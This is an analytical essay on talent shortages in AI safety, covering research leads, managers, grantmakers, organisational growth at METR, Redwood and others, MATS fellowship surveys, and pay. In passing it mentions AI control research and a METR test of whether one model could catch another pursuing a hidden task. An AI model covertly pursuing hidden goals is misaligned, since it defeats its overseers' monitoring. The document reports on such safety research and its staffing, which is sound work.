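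Coefficient Giving's own difficulty in hiring also looks like a shortage of supervisors. It extended its application deadline in May 2026 because it didn't have enough applications. It later told unsuccessful candidates that it had received more than 1,500, according to an email that one of them posted under the job advertisement. Several people found this hard to reconcile with a severe shortage and thought Coefficient Giving should lower its standards. Muehlhauser answered that recent graduates can do the job well and that he had hired four people at about that stage who soon moved a lot of money. But he can take on only so many before he needs more experienced managers, whose time is also scarce.

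Grantmaking and research may compete for the same people. A grantmaker told Zurek that moving a senior AI safety specialist into grantmaking usually means giving up very valuable work elsewhere. If the specialist could have led a research team, the field becomes less able to use the extra money that funders can now give away. This is a reason to hire grantmakers from outside the field or from its junior ranks where possible.

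The number of grantmakers can grow quickly. Zurek reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time. She suspects that growing any faster would hurt quality. These rates are several times higher than the 10–30% a year that Gleave thought most research organisations could manage. The teams started very small, but if a few funders can keep growing at roughly these rates, a shortage of grantmakers should ease sooner than a shortage of research leads.

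### Ideas and the dispute over dilution

Kidd disagrees with people who think the field lacks research directions good enough to justify more staff. He lists several that he thinks could absorb many more people, including governance, interpretability, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm from models that may not share their developers' aims. If ideas were scarce, he adds, the sensible response would be to try many more of them through prizes and programmes for people developing new agendas.

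Project ideas seem plentiful. MATS planned a session at the start of its summer 2026 programme where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere would pitch projects to fellows. Muehlhauser wants founders for dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for checking whether parties keep to AI agreements.

Projects can be plentiful without being good. A critic in the discussion of Kidd's post warned that getting other people to work on the right problem is very difficult, because they tend to slip into an easier one that doesn't matter. If so, hiring 100 experimenters to work on existing agendas could produce many papers that do little to improve safety.

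Oliver Habryka made the fullest case against rapid growth in the same discussion. Kidd had written that he didn't really understand the worry about diluting the field's quality. Kidd argued that growth need not lower the average, because programmes and grantmakers could keep their standards high and most smart people don't work on AI safety yet. Even if the average fell, he expected the field to achieve more in total.

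Habryka replied that standards are hard to maintain when many people want to join a field. Those who feel the field owes them a place push for lower standards and learn to impress whoever is judging them, so tests, references and reputations become less reliable. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades.

Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards with every programme for four years and that he had felt little pressure from people it rejected. He also cited its falling acceptance rates. Habryka pointed out that his own theory predicts falling rates too, since more competition for places gives applicants more reason to game the selection. Kidd accepted that the rates alone didn't refute Habryka's theory. Habryka seems right on this point, because a programme that accepts only 4% of its applicants can still choose the wrong ones.

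Kidd and Habryka's disagreement about the quality of newer fellows is also relevant to the supply of research leads. Kidd thinks that strong Connectors, the people who originate research agendas, have become a smaller share of each cohort, but that their number has generally risen as MATS has grown. The number matters more than the share for the supply of research leads, provided that employers can still identify these people and mentors still have time for them. Kidd gave no counts, so both his view and Habryka's remain impressions.

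Habryka worries more about who runs new organisations. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a charity can keep raising money for research that doesn't help. He therefore thinks that the people in charge need their own understanding of the problem, and that encouraging young people to found something in "AI safety" will mostly produce firms that sell training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups from the field, compared with about 150 organisations that he believed promoted safety. Habryka replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such firms would appear within one or two years.

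Most of this is a stricter version of the claim that research leads are scarce. Habryka wants founders who have shown good strategic judgement in public writing, or who have spent a lot of time learning from someone who has. That roughly describes a research lead with plenty of context, trained by apprenticeship. Kidd agrees that the founder of a research organisation should often lead its papers. Both want roughly the same kind of person to found new research organisations, but Habryka thinks far fewer people qualify.

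He rejects the common conclusion that the field should remove the shortage to grow faster. He says that anyone who just wants more people in AI safety jobs could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind and help them hire, though he thinks the effects would be quite bad. He thinks an organisation that can't find a good lead should stay small, and that leaving the money unspent may do less harm than hiring a poor lead. More research managers wouldn't solve the problem he describes either.

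If Habryka's fear came true, the share of staff who become good leads in the growth model above would fall, even while the number with the title kept rising. This would be hard to detect because the criteria for good strategic judgement seem fuzzy, as someone who asked Habryka how to identify it pointed out. Employers and donors can assess people's public writing, but only someone who already understands the problem can do this well, and those people are busy leading research, mentoring fellows and making grants.

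## How fast AI safety organisations have grown

If a lack of supervisors limits growth, research organisations should grow slowly even when they have money to spare. Adam Gleave's estimate of 10–30% growth a year dates from 2020, when the field had much less money, so records from the past few years are a better test. METR's record is especially useful because METR has recently had more money than it could spend on hiring.

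### METR since 2022

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center. The group announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In April 2026 it had about 30 people, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* By November, METR's staff page listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. Counting Barnes as well as METR's president and two other contributors to its latest report, the organisation had at least 36 people.

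That is growth of about 20% in seven months, or 37% a year if sustained. The April figure of "30-person" is obviously rounded, and if METR had 32 people then, the yearly rate would be 22%. The November total probably leaves some people out, and counting them would raise the rate. METR seems to be growing near the top of Gleave's range or somewhat faster.

METR's output has not obviously suffered. According to its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, it tested whether one AI model could catch another pursuing a hidden task, updated its research on how much AI speeds up software developers, and released a new version of its measure of how long a task AI can complete. The *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June adds METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In the autumn, four METR researchers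 each spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which had 11 contributors, came out two weeks after that report.

METR wrote the two progress reports for its supporters, and a list of publications doesn't measure their quality. Outsiders also can't fully check the Anthropic study. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". Still, an organisation whose newcomers had overwhelmed its senior staff probably wouldn't have taken on several projects of this size in one year.

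### Why METR doesn't grow faster

Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised plenty of money but was struggling to find enough talented researchers. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Business Standard reports that it has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. That would pay 35 people $503,000 a year for four years. Some of the money will go to computing and other costs, but METR could still afford many more staff.

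METR is the clearest recent case of an AI safety research organisation that has money but can't hire quickly enough. It is less clear that it lacks supervisors in particular. Barnes spoke of researchers in general, and the June progress report attributes several excellent hires to "strong interest from candidates". Both statements could be true if many good people apply but few can do METR's work without a lot of help.

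METR's job advertisements suggest that it wants people who can supervise. *Member of Technical Staff, Research* asks for an "effective technical manager" who can judge researchers' work on a range of problems, give useful feedback and catch mistakes early, which is most of a research lead's job. The post pays $250,000 to $450,000 a year, and METR would consider much more for someone exceptional. An older METR advertisement for a research scientist offered $158,000 to $365,000 and listed skill at managing a small team only as a bonus. The two posts may not be equivalent, but this is the change one would expect from an organisation that has found researchers and now needs people to lead them.

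METR also needs good leads because its methods keep going out of date. Most of the tasks behind its original measure of AI abilities took human contractors eight hours or less, and by February even the expanded set was nearly too easy for the best models. METR's trial of AI's effect on software developers also became unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or left out work that they expected AI to speed up. A new graduate can help build longer tasks once someone has decided what the tasks should measure, but that decision takes research taste. However, harder measurement also takes more work from everyone, so a fall in METR's output per person could be due to better AI models rather than a lack of supervision.

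Placing METR staff inside Anthropic adds to the demand for people who can work independently. In October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees, about a sixth of its staff, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have to protect Anthropic's secrets and may have to argue with the company about what they can publish. It would be hard to give this job to someone who needed several hours of help a week.

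METR's difficulty in hiring may have other causes. AI companies want the same researchers, and although METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its careers page, these don't include shares. METR has also tried not to take people away from other good safety work, and avoiding the most obvious candidates makes hiring harder, whatever the total supply. By its chief executive's count, only two or three of its technical staff had previously held full-time jobs in technical AI safety, although others had been involved in the field for years.

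METR has nevertheless hired some experienced people from other groups. Its technical staff now include Ajeya Cotra, who came from Coefficient Giving, and Ryan Greenblatt, previously Redwood Research's chief scientist. Daniel Filan, the MATS research manager, also went to METR. These moves may put people where they are more useful, but they don't increase the number of leads in the field, and Coefficient Giving, Redwood and MATS each have to replace someone senior.

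Other recruits did add to the field. METR hired from leading doctoral programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. It also hired an experienced chief operating officer and someone who had founded a non-profit. METR found at least one senior operator while it was struggling to find researchers, whereas many employers told 80,000 Hours the opposite.

METR assesses frontier AI companies, so it does not accept donations made or directed by their employees. More money from Anthropic's staff can benefit METR only indirectly, for example if they support groups that other donors used to fund, and those donors give more to METR as a result. We therefore can't use an increase in their giving to test directly whether METR lacks people or funds.

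### Redwood Research after 2022

Redwood tried to grow fairly quickly. It ran two programmes for newcomers, a machine-learning bootcamp called MLAB and an interpretability project called REMIX, but by the autumn of 2023 it had decided to scale down.

A shortage of supervisors is a plausible explanation. Interpretability had few settled methods, so newcomers could not follow an established procedure and compare the result with a finished example. They needed someone experienced to judge whether an apparent discovery meant anything. Open Philanthropy had a similar problem with its new analysts in 2018, when it was still working out what good work looked like. An organisation can easily hire more people for this kind of research than its leads can guide.

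But Redwood's research was also changing. Its early work included causal scrubbing, a method for testing whether a proposed explanation of an AI model's behaviour is right, and it later concentrated on AI control. An organisation that loses confidence in a research direction has less for its staff to do, however well it supervises them. Funding is a third possible explanation, because the collapse of FTX in late 2022 made donations to the whole field less certain.

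More supervisors would have helped only if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, Redwood needed a better research direction. Finding one is part of a research lead's job, so a shortage of research leads could still be part of the cause, but a research manager who coached staff and kept projects on schedule would not have solved the problem. The change of direction also doesn't prove that Redwood's leads were poor, since some research fails even under the best leads.

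After Redwood shrank, it did influential work on AI control, now one of the areas that Kidd thinks could absorb many more researchers. This suggests that growing early would have been a mistake if it had committed more people to the old direction. The expansion also trained people who later worked elsewhere, such as Lawrence Chan, who went from Redwood to the Alignment Research Center and then METR. The field therefore gained more from Redwood's attempt to grow than its headcount shows, although Redwood paid for much of the training.

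### Starting with senior scientists

The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce and recruited senior scientists almost immediately. Yarin Gal, who runs a machine-learning research group at Oxford, became its first research director. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at Google DeepMind, later took on a similar role. The institute is now much larger than METR or Apollo.

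If the supervision argument is right, organisations should hire in this order, because a senior scientist can choose the first projects, recognise good applicants and persuade former colleagues to join. But the institute also had government money, official status and access to companies' models from early on. People who would hesitate to join a small charity might be willing to work for a government that had promised to make AI safety a priority. The institute's growth is therefore consistent with the argument, but these advantages could also explain it.

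The institute's first directors let it start quickly, but it then had to keep recruiting people who could run teams under them. It placed about a sixth of the advertisements Zurek counted for posts needing both research and management skills.

LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, had even less trouble finding its first lead, because Bengio had been training researchers for decades and already had his own idea of how to build safer AI. He could also attract donors and applicants more easily than an unknown founder with the same plan. If LawZero grows quickly, it will be impossible to tell how much of that growth comes from his supervision and how much from his reputation. A donor who wants to repeat its success would first have to find another eminent scientist willing to lead a new organisation.

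### Where new organisations find their first leads

An established organisation that loses a research lead can promote someone who knows the work. A new organisation has no such staff, so it needs someone who can choose and judge its research from the first day. In practice, that person is usually a founder.

Several of the better-known organisations started since 2024 got their first leaders from outside the small safety non-profits. Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, came from OpenAI. So did Miles Brundage, who started AVERI to promote independent audits of AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT, started Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI models. Counting Bengio, two of these founders came from OpenAI and three from universities.

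These organisations and their founders are prominent, so they may not be typical. But they show that new organisations can find research leads outside METR, Apollo and Redwood. A founder who comes from a university or an AI company adds a lead to the independent AI safety groups without taking one from any of them, but when a founder leaves an AI safety non-profit, the staff who stay get less supervision.

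A founder can reduce the disruption by taking their team with them. METR did its early work inside the Alignment Research Center, so its staff already had a lead and a research programme when it became independent. Starting inside another organisation also lets a founder find out whether the team works well together before having to manage a board, payroll and fundraising. However, a spin-out mostly moves existing supervision into a separate organisation. It adds capacity only later, if the new organisation can recruit people or raise money that its parent could not.

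Fellowships are the other main source of founders. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a MATS report that 10% of its participants from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. That is a high rate for a programme meant mainly for junior researchers, and, like Hobbhahn's case, it counts against the idea that founders need many years in the field.

The 10% doesn't show how many good research leads MATS has produced. Three participants who start one organisation together count as three founders. Some of the organisations may run courses or advise on policy, and others may have closed. Zurek guesses that only a few of the organisations founded each year achieve much, though she has no data on this.

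Even so, a less experienced founder may not need an original agenda straight away. A small group could spend a year checking other people's results or extending existing research, with regular advice from a senior researcher elsewhere. The members would learn to supervise by doing it, and funders could see their work before paying for a larger team. Little would be lost if the same people would otherwise work alone or leave the field, but if they would have joined METR or Apollo, they would miss the chance to learn from better leads. Habryka would also object that a group can look productive for a year without anyone in it understanding which problems matter.

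New organisations may also lack leads because founding one is unattractive. In most fields, people who run organisations have more status and pay than their employees. Zurek argues that AI safety founders often get no more of either than they would as technical researchers, despite the extra risk and responsibility. She adds that people who work on reducing risk may not enjoy taking risks themselves. If she is right, some researchers already have the experience to lead a new organisation but prefer to keep doing research, and better rewards could persuade them to lead one without years of further training.

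The AI companies are the most obvious place to look. Anthropic alone employs many people with several years' experience of safety research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities or non-profits. The Anthropic listing could make some of them more willing to leave, since anyone who has sold enough shares no longer needs a company salary. It could also lead others to stay until the value of their remaining shares is more certain. If even a handful left to join organisations with five or ten staff, they would make a large difference there, even if their departure had little effect on Anthropic.

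### Faster growth elsewhere

AI companies, grantmakers and policy groups have all grown several times faster than Gleave thought research organisations could. The table compares the rates, with growth at OpenAI and Anthropic averaged over three years.

| Organisation or team | Change in staff | Rough rate a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About 30 to at least 36 between April and November 2026 | 37% |
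| An unnamed AI safety non-profit | Plans to go from about 40 to about 80 in a year | 100% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Five to ten times as many since 2023 | 70–115% |
| Fathom, an AI policy non-profit | More than doubled by October 2025 | Period not stated |
| Longview's grantmakers | 4 to 10 in a year | 150% |
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team | Tripled in a year | 200% |

The grantmakers' growth rates look high mainly because the teams started small. Longview added six people in a year, and METR added at least six in seven months. Starting from 30 people, METR would have to hire 45 in a year to match Longview's 150% growth. A small team may also have spare capacity for supervision at first. If each of Longview's four grantmakers could guide five new colleagues, they could take on 20, so six would be well within their capacity. The same percentage growth would be much harder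 for a research organisation whose leads already had full teams.

Grantmaking also seems easier to teach than leading research, since Muehlhauser's team includes recent graduates. Their colleagues can review a grant before it goes out, while a research team may need months to discover that it chose the wrong experiment. So the growth of grantmaking teams is weak evidence about how fast research organisations could grow.

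Fathom grew by hiring people who already knew their jobs. Its new vice president of communications had advised the US secretary of state, and its vice president of state policy had more than 20 years' experience in government, business and campaigns. Fathom (2025) names six senior people, two of them advisers, and mentions three further hires. If that list is complete and those nine people more than doubled the staff, Fathom had at most eight people before. The recruits needed to learn about AI policy, but their communications and political skills are common outside the field. Fathom's press release doesn't discuss how well they settled in.

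OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to dismiss because neither is small. Since 2023 they have grown their staff by roughly five to ten times and their revenue by over 30 times, according to 80,000 Hours. They do difficult research and have kept producing better AI models during this growth, which disproves any general claim that a research organisation can't grow by more than 30% a year without ruining its work.

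However, the companies had advantages that a safety non-profit usually lacks. They pay extremely well, they can recruit experienced engineers and managers from the rest of the technology industry, and many of their employees work in sales, computing infrastructure or other jobs that don't need a research lead. They can also tell quickly whether much of their work has succeeded, by checking whether a model performs better or a customer pays for it. A safety researcher may have no comparable sign that a project is worth continuing.

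In the growth model above, which assumes a two-year delay in promotion, the number of leads could double every year only if organisations hired as many leads from outside each year as they already had. AI companies can come close to this because the technology industry has a large supply of managers. Safety organisations have a much smaller group to recruit from if they also require context.

A company can also grow fast while some of its teams are short of managers. Anthropic's interpretability team expected a lack of managers to limit its growth in 2024, even though the company was expanding rapidly. The companies' growth has also made the non-profits' shortage worse, because some of the safety researchers who went to Anthropic and OpenAI could have led independent teams. That growth therefore partly reflects the richest employers' ability to outcompete others for scarce people, rather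 than money's ability to overcome the shortage.

The unnamed non-profit's plan to double in a year is therefore ambitious. Suppose 30 of its 40 staff are researchers, in teams of one lead and five others. It would need five more leads within a year, and at the growth model's promotion rate of 10% it would produce two or three. The rest would have to come from outside, or the teams would have to get bigger. 80,000 Hours mentions the plan as evidence of demand for senior managers and operators, who could help with the hiring and the new management structure, but the organisation would still need two or three more people who can run research teams.

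## Can research leaders and managers be hired or trained fast enough?

An AI safety organisation can probably find a research manager within six months. Finding a research lead can take years, unless someone who already has the skills agrees to join. The growth model above used the same two-year delay for everyone an organisation promotes to lead, but the real delay depends on where people come from and is much shorter for some of the four jobs than for others.

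### What higher pay can buy

In autumn 2026, MATS was looking for research managers to start in January. It wanted people with two to five years' experience in some mix of management, mentoring, policy work and research. The table compares its offer with other posts.

| Post | Main job | Advertised pay a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research manager, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Research manager | $100,000–145,000 |
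| Research manager, MATS, Berkeley | Research manager | $130,000–180,000 |
| Senior research manager, MATS, Berkeley | Manages other research managers | Up to $200,000 |
| Research manager, Center for AI Safety | Largely a research lead | $170,000–260,000 |
| Member of technical staff, METR | Largely a research lead | $250,000–450,000 |

Pay rises with the amount of research judgement a job needs. The midpoint of METR's pay range is more than twice the midpoint of MATS's range for an ordinary research manager. People who can judge research are probably harder to find than people who can coach researchers, but AI companies also compete much harder for them.

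For researchers at AI companies, shares are probably a bigger obstacle to moving than base salary. A researcher at Anthropic who was due to receive another $2 million in shares over the next four years would lose $500,000 a year by leaving, more than the top of METR's salary range. A donor could cover that loss for ten such people for $5 million a year, about 2% of the annual giving in the growth model. Few non-profits would want this, because existing staff would ask why they were paid half as much as the new recruits for the same work. But the sum is small enough that a donor who thinks the shortage is real should consider it.

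Higher pay increases the number of research leads in AI safety only if it attracts people from other work, such as a university group or a product team, or keeps people who would otherwise have left the field. A safety lead who leaves Anthropic for a non-profit strengthens independent research but weakens Anthropic's safety work. If non-profits outbid each other for leads, they would mainly raise the salaries of the same people.

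Junior researchers respond less to pay. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that former fellows would have come for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% would have come for nothing. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and used the savings to take about 18 more fellows. It heard of one person who was put off by the lower rate. The survey reached only people who had accepted the earlier terms, as the retrospective notes, so it missed anyone who couldn't afford to come.

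A fellow earned $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month. That is generous for a student, but for a manager with a mortgage it may be a large pay cut with no job at the end. Salaries at AI safety organisations have risen, according to 80,000 Hours, but people who have experience of growing an organisation can often earn more elsewhere. Its advisers sometimes suggest an "impact sabbatical", a few years on lower pay before returning to the private sector. This could work well for a chief operating officer who builds a hiring system that stays in use after they leave. It suits a research lead less, because someone who needs a year to learn the field and leaves after three is fully useful to the organisation for only two years.

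### Why employers want people who know the field

Employers want people with a lot of context partly because senior staff sometimes have to stand in for the founder. 80,000 Hours gives two other reasons. People who believe in an organisation's mission tend to do better work there and enjoy it more. Context also takes a long time to teach, because much of it is unwritten and staff feel too busy with urgent work to train anyone.

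An organisation with too few senior people can't teach newcomers, which is one reason the shortage persists. Some employers have begun to address this through reading groups, conference trips and mentoring by colleagues. These take time at first, as Penrose would have predicted, but a vacancy takes up the founder's time until it is filled.

Employers also differ in how much they require new managers to know. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has a detailed view of the danger from AI, and this view affects all its work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, works on many subjects and has less of a shared view, so an outsider could probably start sooner there than at MIRI.

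One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy, for instance by designing a budget on the assumption that very powerful AI is close. Outsiders have few ways to prove that they can do this, because a manager's best decisions, unlike a researcher's papers, usually stay inside the company. Employers therefore rely on referrals and on meeting people at conferences, and people with demanding jobs and families have the least time for networking.

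Many experienced professionals who apply for jobs that match their background receive a vague rejection early on. 80,000 Hours says this is often because their answers didn't show enough understanding of the organisation's priorities or of AI safety in general. It has also seen employers overlook talented people who had done the reading but couldn't show it on a CV. Several hiring managers find it easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety online, so a few published articles may help more than another line of work experience.

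Other candidates get much further before the employer turns them down. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two work tests that took eight hours. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer wasn't familiar with their earlier submission. Several people told a public health specialist with over 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety. Public health workers, however, often have to act quickly on poor information.

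These are the candidates' own accounts, and employers may remember the same events differently. Some employers have good reasons for caution. One organisation found that people with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. But another employer routinely finds at least 20 applicants in a round who seem ready to advance. If that is common, employers have more trouble choosing between good applicants than finding them.

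### Badly defined posts and narrow searches

Candidates from other industries complain that AI safety employers put all their unmet needs into one job advertisement. A small organisation might advertise for one person to run finance, events and communications, under a title that no finance manager would search for. It could then conclude that there are no good candidates. If it split the post, it might quickly hire an experienced finance manager and require knowledge of AI safety only for the work that needs it.

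Some employers also screen applicants by which programmes and events they have attended and whether they know the field's vocabulary. These are poor measures of judgement, because a weak candidate can learn the vocabulary in a few months and a strong one from another industry may never have heard it. Habryka's worry that people learn to impress whoever is judging them applies to this screening as much as to fellowships, and employers do little to prevent the problem by hiring only people they already know.

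For an organisation of ten, it is sensible to leave a research lead post empty rather than make a bad hire, who could waste a year of several people's work. Waiting makes less sense for a research manager, whose mistakes are easier to notice and correct. If the founder spends a day a week coaching while the manager post is empty, an eight-month search takes about 35 days from the founder's research. An employer could limit the risks of a bad hire and a long vacancy with a short consulting contract, which several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours was an underused way to try people out.

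The main disagreement is over how long it takes to acquire context. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could give mid-career professionals a reasonable amount. It argues that fellowships don't suit these people, who can't easily quit a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no promise of work afterwards. It proposes identifying people with strong records, inviting them to a workshop, paying for their move and then matching them with advisers or a co-founder familiar with the field.

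An early version of this is a workshop called Praxis, whose organisers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade and invited them to two days of talks on AI safety. They now help interested participants apply for jobs, but the post describing the workshop doesn't include how many have found one. Debaters also aren't an obvious choice if the field wants managers, and a commenter worried that brilliant debaters might persuade everyone to pursue the wrong strategy.

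The commenter accepted that someone in operations might need only the basics at first, but thought that most people need longer-term help to learn another way of seeing the world. They also suspected that a difficult route into the field has some value because it selects for commitment, but partly withdrew this because family duties can stop even very committed people. That qualification matters because spending six unpaid months on applications takes savings as well as commitment.

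A week may well be enough to prepare a research manager who already knows how to coach people. MATS asks only for familiarity with the basic ideas about catastrophic AI risk, and welcomes project managers from technology companies. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has said its research manager posts could suit people from teaching, research coordination or programme management. Neither employer seems to require as much knowledge of the field as 80,000 Hours describes for senior operators.

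Whether research leads can be hired or trained fast enough depends on how much of the skill candidates already have. A professor who has supervised doctorates for 15 years has research taste, although some of it may not carry over to AI safety. The professor lacks a sense of which results would make AI safer, but a well-informed adviser can help with that. METR's hiring suggests that an organisation can do respected work with people who learned much of their craft elsewhere. An outsider who has never led research would need to develop both research taste and a sense of which results would make AI safer.

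### Why researchers avoid management

Researchers tend to get more acclaim than the people who keep an organisation running, particularly from outsiders who never see what those people do. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd adds that researchers often have better access to offices and advisers. He attributes this to the field's origins among academics and individual technical workers, who admired original contributions more than the ability to build and lead a large group.

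Kidd notes that many of the field's successful founders, including Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn, hold research-heavy posts. He takes this as a sign that technical prestige earns more status than building organisations does. It could equally mean that AI safety organisations do better when researchers lead them. Habryka replied that MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher or even attempted the kind of work it tried to cultivate, which made the programme harder to steer. If he is right, raising the status of managers who don't do research would attract the wrong leaders, although it might still attract good coaches.

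Wanting to do the job matters as much as its status. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, by someone who coaches fellows at MATS, says that wanting to help people is the one quality a research manager can't learn. The writer enjoys hearing about many research areas but dislikes doing research. The job is a step up for someone like that, but a person who entered AI safety to run experiments may see it as giving up the work they wanted to do, however much recognition it brings.

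Managing is also risky for people early in their careers. Rocket and colleagues report that over 60% of MATS fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme. Three months spent on other people's projects won't produce a first-author paper, and a researcher's own project can slow down in the meantime. MATS has tried to reduce this risk a little, and some of its research managers are co-authors of papers they supported.

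A research management contract can still be worthwhile for someone who already has a few papers and wants to lead a team. On some programmes, a research manager follows five groups at once and sees how their mentors choose questions, handle disagreements and abandon bad ideas. A fellow would need more than a year to work in that many groups. But watching a mentor drop an experiment teaches less than having to make the decision, so the job prepares people better for managing a team than for choosing its research.

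### Promoting the best researcher

Organisations that do promote someone often choose their strongest researcher. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue examined the equivalent choice in sales in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019). The Peter principle is the idea that people who do well keep being promoted until they reach a job they do badly. The study used records of sales staff at 131 American firms to compare each new manager's own earlier sales with how well their team sold after the promotion.

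The firms favoured their best sellers for promotion to manager. Among those promoted, doubling a person's earlier sales was associated with a fall of about 7.5% in their team's sales. People who had often worked with colleagues on sales made better managers, but the firms gave this experience too little weight.

The result shows that the firms set too low a standard for star salespeople's other abilities, not that selling well makes someone a bad manager. Mediocre salespeople were probably promoted because their bosses saw other strengths in them, whereas a star could be promoted on sales alone. The firms may have promoted stars this way knowingly, since the hope of promotion encourages everyone to sell more.

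The study applies well to research managers, whose job is mostly helping other people, but less well to research leads. A sales manager can coach staff without closing the deals, but a lead has to judge whether an experiment was worth running, and people learn much of that judgement by running experiments. Organisations should therefore still want good researchers as leads, but they shouldn't assume that the most productive one will do best, especially if a colleague with slightly fewer papers has spent more time helping others with theirs.

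This also casts some doubt on the conclusion from Lucas's model that further promotions produce weaker leads. If organisations have been picking leads mainly for their own research, some people who ranked lower as researchers may lead better than those already promoted. A team could test this by having several researchers each supervise a fellow for a few months before it chooses a lead.

MATS already provides this kind of trial. Sixteen of its mentors in winter 2023–24 were new to the programme, and mentors reported that their ability to mentor had improved by 18% on average. Nobody tested this independently, and the percentage is hard to interpret. But mentors often named the experience as a benefit, which suggests at least some were using MATS to prepare for leading a team.

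Rocket and colleagues also asked mentors what their fellows could now achieve. Mentors thought that 16% of the 56 fellows they evaluated, or about nine people, could found a new AI safety research organisation, and that 77% could be first author of a paper at a top conference. "Could found" is a loose standard, and mentors have some reason to rate their fellows generously. Still, nine potential founders from one cohort would be a lot for a field that gains perhaps a few dozen organisations a year.

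### Contracts, residencies and courses

Research managers mostly learn on the job. Fellowships hire them for a season, often on contracts of two or three months. Pivotal Research sought several for its winter 2025 fellowship, to work at least 70% of full-time hours with a possible extension. It has also written a detailed guide to the work. *Research Manager, AI Governance* is a 2026 advertisement for a part-time post in London guiding 8 to 14 fellows, open to early-career researchers and operators.

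At CLR's estimate of two to three hours per researcher, that many fellows would take 16 to 42 hours a week. A part-time manager with close to 14 fellows would have to give each one much less attention than CLR does. Such posts let people find out whether they like the work without much commitment, but fellows may get less from an overworked beginner managing 14 people.

People can also practise managing in their spare time. The MATS coach recommends mentoring on Algoverse's research programme, where mentors manage people and projects while separate technical experts advise on the research. Algoverse gives mentors some training at the start and checks on them weekly. The coach next recommends teaching on the ML4Good courses. MATS rejected the coach's first application but made an offer three months later, so even a failed application can shorten the search.

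The Generator Residency is the main new programme for people who want to run organisations and projects rather than do research. Kairos and Constellation planned it for 15 to 30 people from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents spend a few weeks developing a proposal, then carry out a project with a budget and advice from people at organisations such as Redwood and METR. Some can continue for three more months. Two people from the residency organised Praxis.

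| Route | Intended for | Length | People at a time | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract at a fellowship | Early-career researchers and operators | Two or three months | A few per programme | No career outcomes published |
| Generator Residency | Junior generalists | 11 weeks, or longer for some | 15–30 | No job outcomes published; one workshop organised by residents |
| Centre for Effective Altruism accelerator | Mid-career professionals | Four days | Not stated | No outcomes published with the recommendation |
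| Successif | Mid-career professionals | Regular calls until a career change | Not stated | No outcomes published with the recommendation |

Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want a job will have one within a year of the programme's end, so nobody can judge whether they met that target before August 2027. Even if all 30 find jobs, few will be ready to be chief operating officer of a growing organisation. A resident who manages a conference well has shown some of the right abilities but hasn't had to dismiss anyone or reorganise a team.

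80,000 Hours recommends the accelerator, Successif and High Impact Professionals to people who already have management experience. These programmes are aimed at the group most likely to fill senior operator posts quickly. Donors considering a large expansion should ask how many participants got such a post and how many kept it for a year. BlueDot also gives people changing career grants to help with lost income, but a few months of funding can't replace a job offer.

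### What MATS's research managers achieved

MATS has evaluated its research managers in more detail than any other employer discussed here. It tried the role in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez's fellows. Every week a staff member asked each fellow about progress, obstacles and computing needs, then sent Perez a report. He said these reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-on-one check-ins, and MATS extended the system to most of its next cohort.

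Rocket and colleagues surveyed fellows and mentors at the end of that ten-week programme.

| Reported effect of research management | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in what they accomplished | 14% | 12% |
| Average extra productive hours over ten weeks | 21 | 8.9 |
| Median extra productive hours over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |
| Median cash grant they would consider equally valuable | $1,000 | $3,000 |

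Fellows' estimate of 14% is slightly below the figure Filan later used and is based on the same kind of guesswork. MATS had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the research was better. The large gap between the average and median hours suggests a few people benefited a great deal and most benefited modestly. One experienced fellow said having a manager was mostly not a good use of their time, while another said theirs had prevented burnout.

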